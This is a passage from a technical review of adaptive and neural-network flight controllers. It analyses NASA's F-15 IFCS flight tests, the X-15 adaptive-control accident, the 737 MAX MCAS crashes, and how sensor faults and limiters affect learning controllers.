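| WQ4 | The baseline's roll command |
| WQ5 | The baseline's yaw command |
| WQ6 | A constant |
| WQ7 | Angle of attack |

The software updated every weight 80 times a second by the rule

change in weight = -G × (U × input + L × |U| × weight) × 0.0125,

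where U combines the tracking error and its accumulated sum, and G sets the learning speed. The first term is the update law of the running example with its sign reversed, because NASA's controller subtracts the network's output from the command. The second term is a form of leakage that acts only while there is an error.

The three networks were simple and shallow. They were of a type called sigma-pi, which normally multiplies inputs together before weighting them, but NASA dropped these products to keep the number of weights small. Each network was then little more than a weighted sum of its inputs, with 23 weights in all. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes point out that changing the weights on the baseline controller's own signals is mathematically equivalent to changing that controller's gains.

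The designers capped every weight and gave every input a dead zone so that the network would not respond to the errors of an undamaged aircraft. To size the dead zones, they flew an undamaged aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator and set each threshold at 120 per cent of the largest error they saw. A separate limiter restricted sudden changes in the network's output.

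Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues simulated a jammed tail surface and found that the network reduced the unwanted vertical acceleration during rolls by about 40 per cent. But they replayed prepared stick movements, so the simulation left out the pilot's reactions to the aircraft, which caused the worst problem in flight.

### Two pilots and a jammed tail

The two movable halves of the F-15's horizontal tail, called stabilators, control most of its pitch and much of its roll. To simulate a jam, the computer held the left stabilator still, either at its trim position (its setting for steady flight) or 2 or 4 degrees from it. A pitch command then had half its intended effect, and moving the stick forwards or backwards produced more roll than pitch.

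The pilots flew in formation with an F-18 at 20,000 feet, deliberately moved out of position and then returned to it. They rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, or satisfactory. Ratings of 4 to 6 are Level 2, which means that deficiencies make the pilot work harder or perform worse. At 7 or above, the pilot can't do the task adequately with tolerable effort. A second scale, from 1 to 6, rates pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response sustain each other. A rating of 4 means that oscillations develop under tight control, and a 5 means that they grow.

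The table gives the ratings for holding a precise position. Without a failure, both pilots gave a 2.

| Left stabilator | Pilot | Handling, network off | Handling, network on | Oscillation, network off | Oscillation, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, then 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | pitch 4, roll 7 | 4 | pitch 2, roll 4 |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
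| 2° from trim | B | 3 | pitch 4, roll 7 | 2 | pitch 2, roll 5 |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | pitch 4, roll 4 | 2 | pitch 2, roll 2 |

Pilot A's best result came with the stabilator failed 2 degrees from trim. The pilot found the aircraft less sluggish, and flight data supported this. The frequency at which the pitch response peaked rose from about 2.1 to almost 3 radians per second, and the network cut the unwanted roll near that frequency by 30 per cent. With the same failure, pilot B ran into a roll oscillation and rated roll control 7.

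The pilots were also adapting to the trim failure. With the network off both times, pilot A rated it 5 on the first attempt and 3 on a later date. Without noticing, the pilots had learned to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. The team aimed to show an improvement of one full level. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues note in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the network achieved this against pilot A's first rating but made no difference against the second. The second comparison is fairer because pilot A had by then learned to fly with the failure.

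The order of the tests also favoured the network. Pilots flew each failure with the network off and then on, so they had more practice by the second run. Pilot B's ratings for roll still worsened with the network on. This makes the evidence of harm more convincing than the evidence of benefit, though the evidence of harm comes from one pilot and a handful of flights.

A second task, keeping a gunsight on an aircraft in a 3g turn, caused trouble in pitch instead. With the stabilator at trim, turning the network on worsened pilot B's rating for pitch oscillation from 2 to 5 and pilot A's overall oscillation rating from 2 to 3. But pilot A found it easier to bring the sight onto the target, and that rating improved from 5 to 3. For the same failure, whether the network helped depended on the pilot, the task and the axis.

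These flights could not show whether the network would save an aircraft that a pilot would otherwise lose. NASA ruled out jams of more than 4 degrees, because the aircraft might have lurched dangerously if the research system had switched off. The baseline controller handled the remaining failures well enough that the network had little to improve.

### How a dead zone hid the roll error

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recorded the weights at the end of each formation task and used them as constants in a linear model of the aircraft. In the two cases that pilot B rated 7, the roll response to the stick dropped sharply above 4 to 5 radians per second. A normal aircraft's roll response falls off more gradually.

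They then changed one weight at a time for the failure 2 degrees from trim. The main cause was WQ4, the weight that feeds roll into the pitch command, which had reached 0.33. On an undamaged aircraft it would mostly affect pitch. But with one stabilator jammed, a pitch command also produces roll, so WQ4 created an extra feedback loop around roll. Setting it to zero restored a normal roll response in the model but brought back some of the unwanted pitching that WQ4 had adapted to suppress.

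A better remedy was to move WP1, a weight in the roll network, from -0.15 to its limit of -0.5. This restored the desired roll response with WQ4 still at 0.33 and had no apparent drawback in the model. During the flight, WP1 had offset the effect of WQ4 when the stabilator was 4 degrees from trim, and pilot B encountered no oscillation.

WP1 stayed at -0.15 because of its dead zone. The weight had changed when the stabilator jammed, but formation flying is mostly a pitch task, and the roll errors that followed were all below the threshold, even during the roll oscillation. The learning rule therefore received zero and did not change the weight. In the running example, a dead zone of 0.2 would likewise let an oscillation of 0.15 continue for as long as the pilot kept it going.

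This explanation is convincing because the model reproduced the aircraft's measured responses well and the recorded signals show the dead zone removing the error. But it is an after-the-fact analysis, and NASA did not repeat the flight with only that dead zone changed. A smaller dead zone would also have made weight drift more likely.

A weight limit also restricted the pitch axis. The weight WQ1 generally reached its limit of -0.5 during the formation task. According to the published equations, that value increases the pitch command by half, but the command must double to compensate for a tail that has lost half its effect. Other weights could make up part of the difference, but the pitch response never fully matched the reference model.

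### An aircraft that becomes unstable

The other simulated failure changed how the canards responded to angle of attack. A multiplier of 1 kept their normal movement, and negative values reversed it, which made the aircraft less stable. In early flights with a multiplier of -0.5, the network improved pilot A's ratings in both tasks. Pilot B found pitch better but roll worse in the gunsight task. The failure was milder in flight than in the simulator, so NASA went on to larger multipliers.

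Bosworth measured the stability margins in these later flights in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. The phase margin is the extra lag that would make the loop oscillate, expressed in degrees of a 360-degree cycle. The same phase margin corresponds to a shorter delay at a higher frequency. The running example has a phase margin of 71 degrees at 2.8 radians per second, which corresponds to the 0.44-second delay given earlier. The table adds the tolerable delays calculated from Bosworth's margins and frequencies.

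| Canard multiplier | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on | Tolerable delay, network off | Tolerable delay, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° | 0.24 s | 0.21 s |
| -1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° | 0.24 s | 0.20 s |
| -1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° | 0.21 s | 0.22 s |
| -1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |

At a multiplier of -1.5, the network raised the phase margin from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees. With the network, the loop gain could also fall by 44 per cent, rather than 18 per cent, before the aircraft became unstable. This is the programme's best evidence that the network could make an aircraft safer after a failure that severe.

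The tolerable delay improved much less than the phase margin, from 0.15 to 0.21 seconds. The network had restored the phase margin by raising the gain, which made the loop respond at higher frequencies, where a given delay removes more degrees of phase. At a multiplier of -1.0, the phase margin rose while the tolerable delay fell from 0.24 to 0.20 seconds. Phase margins alone could therefore mislead an engineer worried about a slow sensor or computer.

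The weights also did not settle. The pilot ended each series of manoeuvres with a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth faster and faster. When the pilot repeated the sweep at a multiplier of -1.5 without resetting the network, WQ1 reached its limit and the loop gain rose again. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but its response now tended to peak at about 15 radians per second.

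The reference model caused some of this change by commanding faster motion than the aircraft could deliver, which produced an error that drove the weights towards a higher gain. Bosworth accepts that normal flying would not include the fastest part of a sweep, but expects an abrupt evasive manoeuvre or a gust might have a similar effect. The higher gain reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The learning rule did not use a measurement of stability margin, so it could respond only after an oscillation had produced an error.

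This is a milder form of the drift in the earlier example, with better tracking and a smaller margin. The weight limits kept the F-15's gain from rising indefinitely, but some combinations of weights within those limits may still have been unsafe.

### Measuring a system that keeps changing

Phase margin is a property of a control loop whose rules stay the same. To measure it, engineers feed in oscillations at many frequencies and record how much the loop amplifies and delays each one. The F-15's network kept learning while the pilot tested these frequencies, so its weights were different at low frequencies than at high ones, and the measurements did not all come from the same controller.

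Bosworth calculated the margins by combining the aircraft's response to the stabilators, measured in flight, with a model of the controller. The response could be measured directly because the learning took place elsewhere in the loop. The model used the controller's known equations, with the weights fixed at their average over the sweep.

Bosworth calls the choice of the average somewhat arbitrary, and an average can hide the worst moment. In the earlier drift example, the midpoint gain gives a tolerable delay of 0.18 seconds, but by the end the loop can tolerate only 0.115 seconds. Bosworth therefore repeated the calculation with weights from several moments. The resulting responses lay on either side of the directly measured response, which suggests the approximation was reasonable for these flights.

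Freezing the weights also leaves out the effects of learning. A loop can be stable for every fixed set of weights and still behave badly when the weights change quickly. The table gives margins for the aircraft after a particular series of manoeuvres, and a different series could have produced different margins.

### The revised F-15 controller

NASA redesigned the network before the F-15 retired in January 2009. Burken, Hanson and colleagues found in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the old design's most damaging feature was its choice of inputs. Several inputs contained the baseline controller's response to the tracking error, and the learning signal came from the same error.

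A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the baseline's feedback is 3e, where e is the tracking error, and the network adds w × 3e to it. With e as the learning signal, the update law becomes

dw/dt = γ × 3e × e = 3γe².

A square is never negative, so the weight can only rise, and the gain with it, whatever the cause of the error. Delay makes this worse because it creates errors that no weight can remove. On the F-15, signals took four or five steps of 0.0125 seconds to pass between the network's computer and the flight computer. With a delay of five steps, or 0.0625 seconds, the running example would become unstable once its effective gain passed about 24.

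The new inputs came from the reference model and the sensors and excluded the baseline's response to errors. Burken and colleagues replaced the dead zone on each input with one for each axis, so that an error would adjust all the weights on an axis or none of them. They set the roll dead zone at 2 degrees per second. They also slowed learning during large commands, made unused weights decay and gave the yaw network a measurement of sideslip, the sideways angle between the aircraft's nose and its path through the air.

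With the left stabilator jammed at trim, pilots rolled from one bank angle to another. The peak error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without a network, no better with the old network and 7 with the new one. In formation flight, the average rating for holding position was 4 without a network, 5 with the old one and 3 with the new one.

The halved error is stronger evidence than the ratings. The average of 5 appears to combine a 3 from pilot A and a 7 from pilot B, so it describes neither pilot's experience. The average of 4 appears to include pilot A's first attempt, before that pilot had learned to fly with the failure. Burken and colleagues say that a definitive comparison would need more ratings.

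The flights also do not show which of the five changes helped. The improvement came from some combination of better-chosen inputs and a better learning rule, not from a larger network, since the number of inputs fell from 23 to 22.

### NASA's simpler F/A-18 controllers and piloted L1 tests

Both the first learning controller and its redesign needed a lot of adjustment. Bomben and colleagues reported that the first needed so much tuning in the simulator that it contradicted the promise of coping with unforeseen failures. In 2009 NASA began a new project, Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control. According to Emami and colleagues, one of its main aims was to find adaptive controllers that were simple enough to understand and could pass safety checks.

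The new test aircraft was an F/A-18. Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, lists its advantages, including the production control system as a backup and instruments that measured wing bending. The baseline controller used dynamic inversion, as Miller describes. In flights that began in 2010, the simplest adaptive version had one adjustable parameter for pitch and one for roll. A second version kept those parameters but used a more elaborate update law, and a third added another parameter to each axis.

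Adding one feature at a time shows more clearly whether complexity is worthwhile than changing five at once. Two pilots compared the three versions with the baseline under several simulated failures, and even the simplest could improve the handling in some of them. With so few parameters, engineers can plot how each one changes and analyse the control loop at every value that parameter may take. But one parameter can correct only one kind of error. For example, a parameter that changes roll damping can't cancel the roll that a pitch command produces after a tail surface jams.

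In 2015 pilots tested an L1 adaptive controller on a Learjet that the flight-test company Calspan had equipped to imitate aircraft with poor handling. The controller brought the response closer to normal for several of the imitated failures. This supports the claim that the L1 filter makes the response predictable to a pilot. The test provides little evidence about neural networks, because the controller estimated the total disturbance directly rather than representing it with a network.

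### Learned control on full-size aircraft since 2022

The most informative recent flights used a Cessna Citation II business jet. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that began each trial with no model of the aircraft. The controller estimated a local linear model from sensor data and used reinforcement learning to find commands that would keep future tracking errors small. It contained no neural network and replaced the baseline controller instead of correcting it, but it learned in flight and moved the control surfaces.

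Of 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023, Konatala and colleagues marked five as failures. In two of these, the program had learned a model with the wrong signs, and in one it visibly moved the controls the wrong way. Most neural designs in this field assume that the direction of a control's effect is known, but this program had to learn it. In the other three failures, all in roll, either the controller was still poorly trained when it took over or the aircraft had already left level flight.

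At first the program learned a model, trained the controller and then held both fixed. In August 2023 the team let learning and training continue together in flight, and all 11 trials flown this way succeeded. They included flights with the landing gear down and with the flaps at 15 and 40 degrees, although the flight at 40 degrees was slightly oscillatory. With only 11 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 24 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

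The conditions were also easier than those on the F-15. The computer controlled one axis at a time and generated its own commands, so no pilot was in the loop. Each trial started with 20 to 25 seconds of preset control movements, from which the program learned its model. A damaged aircraft might not stay under control for that long. The lowered gear and flaps changed the aircraft in a known and reversible way, whereas a jammed tail surface couples pitch with roll.

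Researchers returned to neural networks for aircraft of this size in 2025 and 2026. *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* (Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez, 2026) comes closest to a baseline controller with a corrective network. It combines dynamic inversion with an adaptive network to control the pitch rate of a Cessna Citation X. The inversion uses a model that the software re-estimates during flight, which leaves less error for the network to correct. However, the model and the network then adapt at the same time, and an error in one can make the other adapt incorrectly.

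Researchers at Delft University of Technology, which jointly operates the Citation II, have turned to deep reinforcement learning. Jansen and Kampen (2025), in *Longitudinal Handling Qualities Evaluation for Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Flight Control*, study how an aircraft handles under such a controller. Neumark (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, addresses the transfer of a deep network with memory from simulation to reality. Both questions have to be settled before a pilot can rely on such a network. The F-15 flights show why transfer is a concern, because the simulator predicted a larger benefit than the flights delivered and did not reveal pilot B's roll oscillation.

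### Simple or rich networks

The main argument for a simple network is that engineers can find out what went wrong. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes could trace the roll oscillation to WQ4 because that weight had a physical meaning and they could set it to zero in a model. If 20,000 weights in the inner layers of a deep network had produced the same oscillation, changing them one at a time would probably have explained little.

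Simple networks also need less information from the flight. When a pilot moves the stick diagonally, pitch and roll change together, and the data can't show which of them caused an error. During the formation task, the manoeuvres didn't provide enough information to determine even the F-15's 23 weights.

Richer networks could help because aerodynamics and the effects of damage are rarely linear. A weighted sum of the F-15's inputs can change gains and cancel steady errors, but it can't represent a force that depends on speed multiplied by angle of attack. The team also had to foresee which signals the network would need, and found that the network couldn't reduce the coupling between pitch and roll without explicit paths between them. A deep network can learn such combinations of signals from data. *Neural-Fly* compared learned functions with constants and found evidence that the learned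 functions help on a drone.

The F-15's worst result doesn't support the richer design, however. Some value of WP1 in the simple network would have restored the roll response, but the learning rule failed to reach it. A deep network behind the same dead zone would have received the same zero signal. Its extra layers would have helped only with errors that the simple network could not represent.

*Neural-Fly*'s split between frozen layers and adapting coefficients is a possible compromise. Engineers could study the frozen functions on the ground and track the coefficients in the air, much as they did with the F-15's weights. To gather training data, a team can record in advance how wind varies, but not every way a tail might jam or a wing might break. For failures outside the training data, the frozen functions may be no better than the F-15's hand-picked inputs, and they would be harder to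 diagnose.

On present evidence, designers of a piloted aircraft should start with the smallest network that can represent the failures they expect. More layers would be justified if they gave better results than the simple network with the same pilots, failures and learning rule. The F-15 flights can't show whether they would, because the network never had more than one simple layer, and the learning rule and inputs changed together.

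## Accident records and tests with faulty sensors

Accident records contain little evidence about corrective networks, because most of the networks that have flown were on research aircraft or laboratory drones, and laboratory crashes rarely enter such records. Joshi and colleagues, for example, lost control of a small drone with nobody on board during their broken-rotor tests.

The closest precedent in crewed flight is the 1967 loss of the third X-15 rocket plane, which had an adaptive flight control system but no neural network. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That claim covers accidents only up to 2014 and excludes drones and accidents without deaths.

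A single accident can show how a self-adjusting controller goes wrong, but not how often. The three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them by the aircraft with the adaptive controller. The only fatal flight was among those 65, but the chance of that would be about one in three even if adaptation had no effect on safety.

### How the X-15 set its own gain

An X-15 was dropped from a bomber at 45,000 feet, climbed above most of the atmosphere on rocket power and glided back. Its control surfaces were powerful at low altitude but almost useless at the top of the climb, where small thrusters took over. Two of the aircraft had fixed-gain controllers, and the third had the MH-96, an adaptive controller that set its gain by testing how much the control loop could tolerate without becoming unstable.

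NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the controller adjusted its gain. The controller compared the measured rotation rate with a reference model and multiplied the difference by the gain. A filter picked out any oscillation near the frequency at which the loop would become unstable. The gain fell if the oscillation was larger than a preset size and rose otherwise, which was meant to keep the gain at the edge of instability.

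In the running example with a delay of 0.15 seconds, the edge is at a gain of about 9.84. If the actuator loses half its effectiveness, the edge moves to about 19.7. The gain rises with it, so the vehicle responds as before. The method needs no model of the aircraft. Pilots preferred the adaptive X-15 for flights out of the atmosphere.

The weakness is that turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements also affect the filtered signal, as Thompson and Welsh note in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. Any of these can look like an oscillating loop and drive the gain too low. The opposite error occurs when a large, slow signal saturates the electronics and masks the oscillation, so the gain rises until the loop becomes unstable. Both errors occurred on the aircraft's last flight.

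### The last flight of the third X-15

On 15 November 1967, one minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, which put electrical noise into the aircraft's systems for almost three minutes. The noise repeatedly lowered the controller's gains. Nobody had tested the experiment for the conditions of such a flight.

Low gain alone would have mattered little in the atmosphere, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at the minimum. But the MH-96 also switched the thrusters on when the average gain rose above 90 per cent of the maximum, and off when it fell below 60 per cent. Because the gains were held down, the thrusters stayed off for most of the time that the aircraft was too high for its control surfaces to work. The cockpit had no indicator to show that they were off. By coincidence, they had also just come back on each time the pilot, Major Michael Adams, was due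 to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when he tested it.

NASA's engineers had seen a version of this fault in the simulator, where a sharp stick movement could lower the gain enough to disconnect the thrusters. They added a filter and changed the switching rule, which fixed the problem for stick movements, but the noise on the last flight lasted much longer.

Adams eventually switched to a separate hand controller that operated the thrusters directly. He apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and turned the aircraft further off course. It was flying sideways at 240,000 feet when it entered a spin. About ten seconds later, a circuit designed to detect a failed yaw gyroscope disconnected a working one, because the yaw rate had passed 20 degrees per second. The designers had assumed that only a broken gyroscope would produce such a reading.

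The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. By then, the large commands and rotation rates had masked the oscillation signal and driven the gains to their maximum, just when the thickening air required lower gains. The tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle every 1.5 seconds. The same surfaces controlled roll, so Adams lost effective roll control too. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, according to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

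Investigators have disagreed about the cause. According to the Astronauts Memorial Foundation's *Michael J. Adams*, the accident board attributed the heading error to distraction, misreading of the display and possible vertigo. Barshi and colleagues place more weight on the untested experiment, and on the fact that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control warned Adams. Controllers had seen erratic data and acknowledged his report of malfunction lights, yet kept telling him that the flight looked good. In their reanalysis, Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

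The findings on the adaptive controller are more consistent. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation of the control surfaces destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented this by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control. They add that the MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain. Thompson and Welsh think the adaptive concept was not solely responsible, since faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have avoided this particular failure. They still consider it partly at fault, because the system was supposed to work despite such practical limits.

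### A simulation of the accident

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller to find out whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved it. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controls pitch and roll. Under the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and fell into a spin, and the adaptive gain began to oscillate. When they replaced the MH-96 with a baseline controller plus an adaptive correction, a design with a stability proof, the simulated aircraft completed the flight.

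The simulation's resemblance to the accident is weaker evidence than it looks. NASA's accounts describe noise that lowered the gains and shut off the thrusters, but they mention no weakened control surface. The simulation has no thrusters. It limits how far the control surfaces can move, but Dydek and colleagues describe no limit on how fast they can move. The real surfaces were moving at their maximum rate when the aircraft broke up. Swinging a surface 10 degrees either way once a second would require a peak rate of 63 degrees per second, more than twice the actuators' maximum.

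The simulation also did not reproduce two events. Its wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive, and its aircraft never recovered from the spin, whereas the real one recovered and then broke up. Dydek and colleagues say that no flight recordings were available and work from the radio transcript. Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight, including the gain and the tail position, which would have allowed a stricter comparison.

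The test therefore supports the claim that the modern controller copes with a sudden 80 per cent loss on one surface, a severe fault. The simulation never fed noise into the adaptation, so the test does not support the statement that the controller would have completed all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights safely. The later journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, is more cautious and describes how the events "might have led" to the crash.

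### MCAS and a misaligned sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are a simpler case because the software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), did not adapt. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose when the angle of attack appeared too high. Albright (2019) explains in *Case Study Lion Air 610* that Boeing added MCAS because larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled in some rare conditions. Like a corrective network, MCAS read a sensor and added its own command to those already controlling the aircraft.

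On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor the day before. An earlier repair had left that sensor 21 degrees out of alignment, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. MCAS relied on that sensor alone, and the reading stayed wrong, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots raised it.

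The aircraft had a second angle-of-attack sensor, and comparing the two sensors' readings could have revealed the fault. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the alert for disagreement between the sensors was not working. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

The fault became much worse because MCAS acted repeatedly. A cap on each movement gives little protection if the function can act again on the same wrong reading, since five movements of 1 degree add up to 5 degrees. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* quotes Boeing as saying that the redesigned MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, only once in response to a wrong reading, and only up to a limit that the pilot could override with the control column.

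The single sensor was only part of the explanation. Bellamy (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators did not name one cause but listed 89 findings, including some on pilot training, incomplete reporting of faults and weak oversight of certification. In March 2019, another 157 people died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX. Albright, a pilot, worries that blaming the design will distract from the need for better training.

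MCAS shows that a corrective function can be dangerous even when it does not adapt and computes exactly what its designers specified, so freezing a neural network's weights does not protect against a false input. MCAS provides no evidence about whether a neural network would fail more or less often than fixed software.

### When a sensor fault looks like a change in the plant

A corrective network usually shares its sensors with the baseline controller, so one wrong signal affects both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or causes errors in several parts meant to back each other up. Adaptation makes the problem harder because the network may correct for the sensor's error as if the plant had changed.

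The running example shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose the sensor reads y = x + s, where x is the true tilt and s is a constant offset. The plant obeys dx/dt = x + u, so the reading obeys

dy/dt = y + u - s.

The equation would be the same if the sensor were healthy and a steady wind subtracted s from dx/dt. A computer that has only the readings and its own commands cannot distinguish the wind from a faulty sensor, however good its algorithm. Yet it needs to correct for a real wind and ignore a false reading.

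Suppose the tilt sensor reads 0.2 too high while the pilot asks for level flight. With the baseline u = -3y alone, the true tilt settles at -0.3 and the reading at -0.1. If a network then adds a constant correction and adjusts it until the reading matches the reference model, the correction settles at 0.2, as if it were cancelling a wind. The reading goes to zero, but the true tilt is -0.2.

Adaptation slightly reduces the true error here because this unstable plant magnifies the sensor offset when the baseline acts alone. For a plant that is stable by itself, such as dx/dt = -x + u with the baseline u = -y, adaptation doubles the error from 0.1 to 0.2. The baseline alone moves this plant's state by only part of the offset, whereas adapting until the measured tracking error disappears moves it by the full offset.

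In both cases, adaptation also hides the sensor fault. Before the network adapts, the reading differs from the reference model by 0.1, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would raise an alarm. Afterwards, the reading matches the model exactly while the vehicle flies tilted. If the sensor then recovers, the learned correction of 0.2 remains and pushes the first vehicle towards a tilt of 0.1 in the opposite direction until the network unlearns it.

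A sensor that reads only half the true tilt gives dy/dt = y + 0.5u. This is also the equation for an actuator that has lost half its effectiveness, a fault that designers install corrective networks to handle. With a commanded tilt of 1, the network would adapt until the reading was 1 and the true tilt was 2.

Sudden sensor faults are easier to catch than gradual ones. If the offset of 0.2 appears within a hundredth of a second, the reading changes at 20 units per second, far faster than the plant can move. If the offset builds up over a minute, no single reading looks unusual.

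### Sensor errors chosen to do harm

Faults of constant size are a mild test. A harsher test uses adversarial inputs, which are errors chosen to do the most damage within some size limit. An attacker might inject such errors, but they are also useful as a worst case for faults that engineers have not foreseen.

In the running example, suppose the loop has a delay of 0.15 seconds and the sensor error never exceeds 0.1. The table shows the size of the true tilt when the pilot asks for level flight, first with a constant error and then with one that oscillates at 9 radians per second, or about once every 0.7 seconds. All three loops are stable.

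| Frozen network's slope k | Effective gain | Constant error of 0.1 | Oscillating error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| +1.5 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| -5 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

The network with slope -5 looks best in a test with a constant offset, but with the oscillating error the vehicle tilts 11 times as far as it does with the baseline alone. The network's high gain brings the loop close to its delay limit of 0.18 seconds, and a loop near that limit amplifies errors at the frequency where it would become unstable. The network with slope +1.5 has the opposite weakness. An engineer who tested only one kind of error would therefore rank the two networks wrongly.

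A deep network's slope also changes with the vehicle's state, so a thorough search has to vary when the error occurs as well as its size and frequency. If the network is adapting, an error too small to matter at first can change the weights until the error does matter, as in Rohrs's counterexample.

### Simulated hardovers on the F-15

The F-15 team injected faults into the network's output. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) explains that the network ran on a research processor with no duplicate. The team judged that the network's worst failure would probably be a hardover, a command that drives a control surface rapidly to an extreme and holds it there. The pilot required that disconnecting the network never change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight.

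The first safeguard disconnected the network when the aircraft left a permitted range of angles, rates and accelerations. In the simulator, a nose-up hardover triggered it at 6 g, but the aircraft was already pitching so fast that the acceleration peaked at about 10.5 g. A roll hardover never triggered it, because the sideways acceleration stayed within the range. The team then added a limiter that reacted to the network's command rather than the aircraft's response, and the peak fell to about 2.3 g.

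The team next combined hardovers with simulated damage. With the canards' response to angle of attack reversed at half strength, a hardover produced a peak of 11 g without the limiter and about 2.5 g with it. Without the limiter, the load on the forward fuselage was more than twice the design limit. With the left stabilator jammed at trim, the peak was 8.5 g without the limiter and 2.5 g with it. The team repeated such tests throughout its load-testing manoeuvres, starting the hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. It normally cleared a manoeuvre for flight only if the load stayed below 80 per cent of the design limit.

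Testing at many moments is sound, because the same fault does different damage in level flight and in a hard turn. But the results depend on the simulator, which the team had also used to tune the limiter. In one comparison with a jammed stabilator, the simulated motion closely matched the flight, and only the yaw network's output, which was very small, matched poorly.

In a few simulated runs with the most severe failures, the limiter also disconnected a correctly working network almost as soon as it engaged, because the large corrections those failures required resembled a fault. The team avoided this by replaying recorded pilot inputs instead of preset stick movements, since a pilot compensates for some of the failure.

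A hardover test does not cover the sensor faults described above. In the running example, a false offset that builds up to 0.2 over a minute leads to a correction that builds up to 0.2 at the same rate. A limiter designed to stop a violent command would let that correction through.

### Redundant sensors, estimates and stopped learning

The usual defence is to install more than one sensor. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement, and a third can show which one is wrong, if they fail independently. The X-15's adaptive controller had almost all its electronics duplicated and suffered only two lasting failures in 65 flights, each confined to one axis. This is good evidence that duplication deals with ordinary component failures. But the arcing motor disturbed every channel of data the aircraft sent to the ground, and affected the gains even though the designers had supposedly isolated the control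 system.

The F-15's redesigned yaw network needed a sideslip signal. Larson and colleagues write that the quality of this signal was uncertain, so they let the pilot choose among four sources: a sensor on the nose boom, a filtered version of that sensor's signal, a value from the aircraft's central computer and an estimate. The software could switch between them without being rebuilt.

This was a sensible precaution for a research programme, but it gave less protection than four sensors would. Two of the sources came from the same boom, so a bent boom would have made both wrong. Filtering removes noise but adds delay, and it does not remove a constant offset. Each setting also gave the network only one source, so somebody had to notice a bad signal and select another.

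An estimated signal is independent of the faulty sensor, but it usually depends on a model of the aircraft, which after damage may be as wrong as the sensor. A better check uses a different physical measurement. In the running example, a gyroscope could measure how fast the tilt is changing, and adding up its readings would give the change in tilt without a model of the plant. A gust changes both this total and the tilt sensor's reading, whereas a growing offset in the tilt sensor changes only the sensor's reading. If the gyroscope's own error may be as large as 0.01 per second, the check can reveal an offset of 0.2 that develops in five seconds, but not one that takes a minute, because the gyroscope's accumulated error could by then have reached 0.6.

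Stopping adaptation prevents the network from learning a false correction. On the F-15, the limiter sent a signal to stop learning as soon as it began to restrict the network's command, and disconnected the network if the restriction persisted. The hardover tests show that the whole arrangement limited the loads, but they don't isolate the effect of the stop signal. But even with learning stopped, the baseline controller still reads the bad sensor, so in the running example the true tilt would stay at -0.3. If an impact caused the wrong tilt reading and also damaged the aircraft, stopping would block the learning needed to compensate for the damage.

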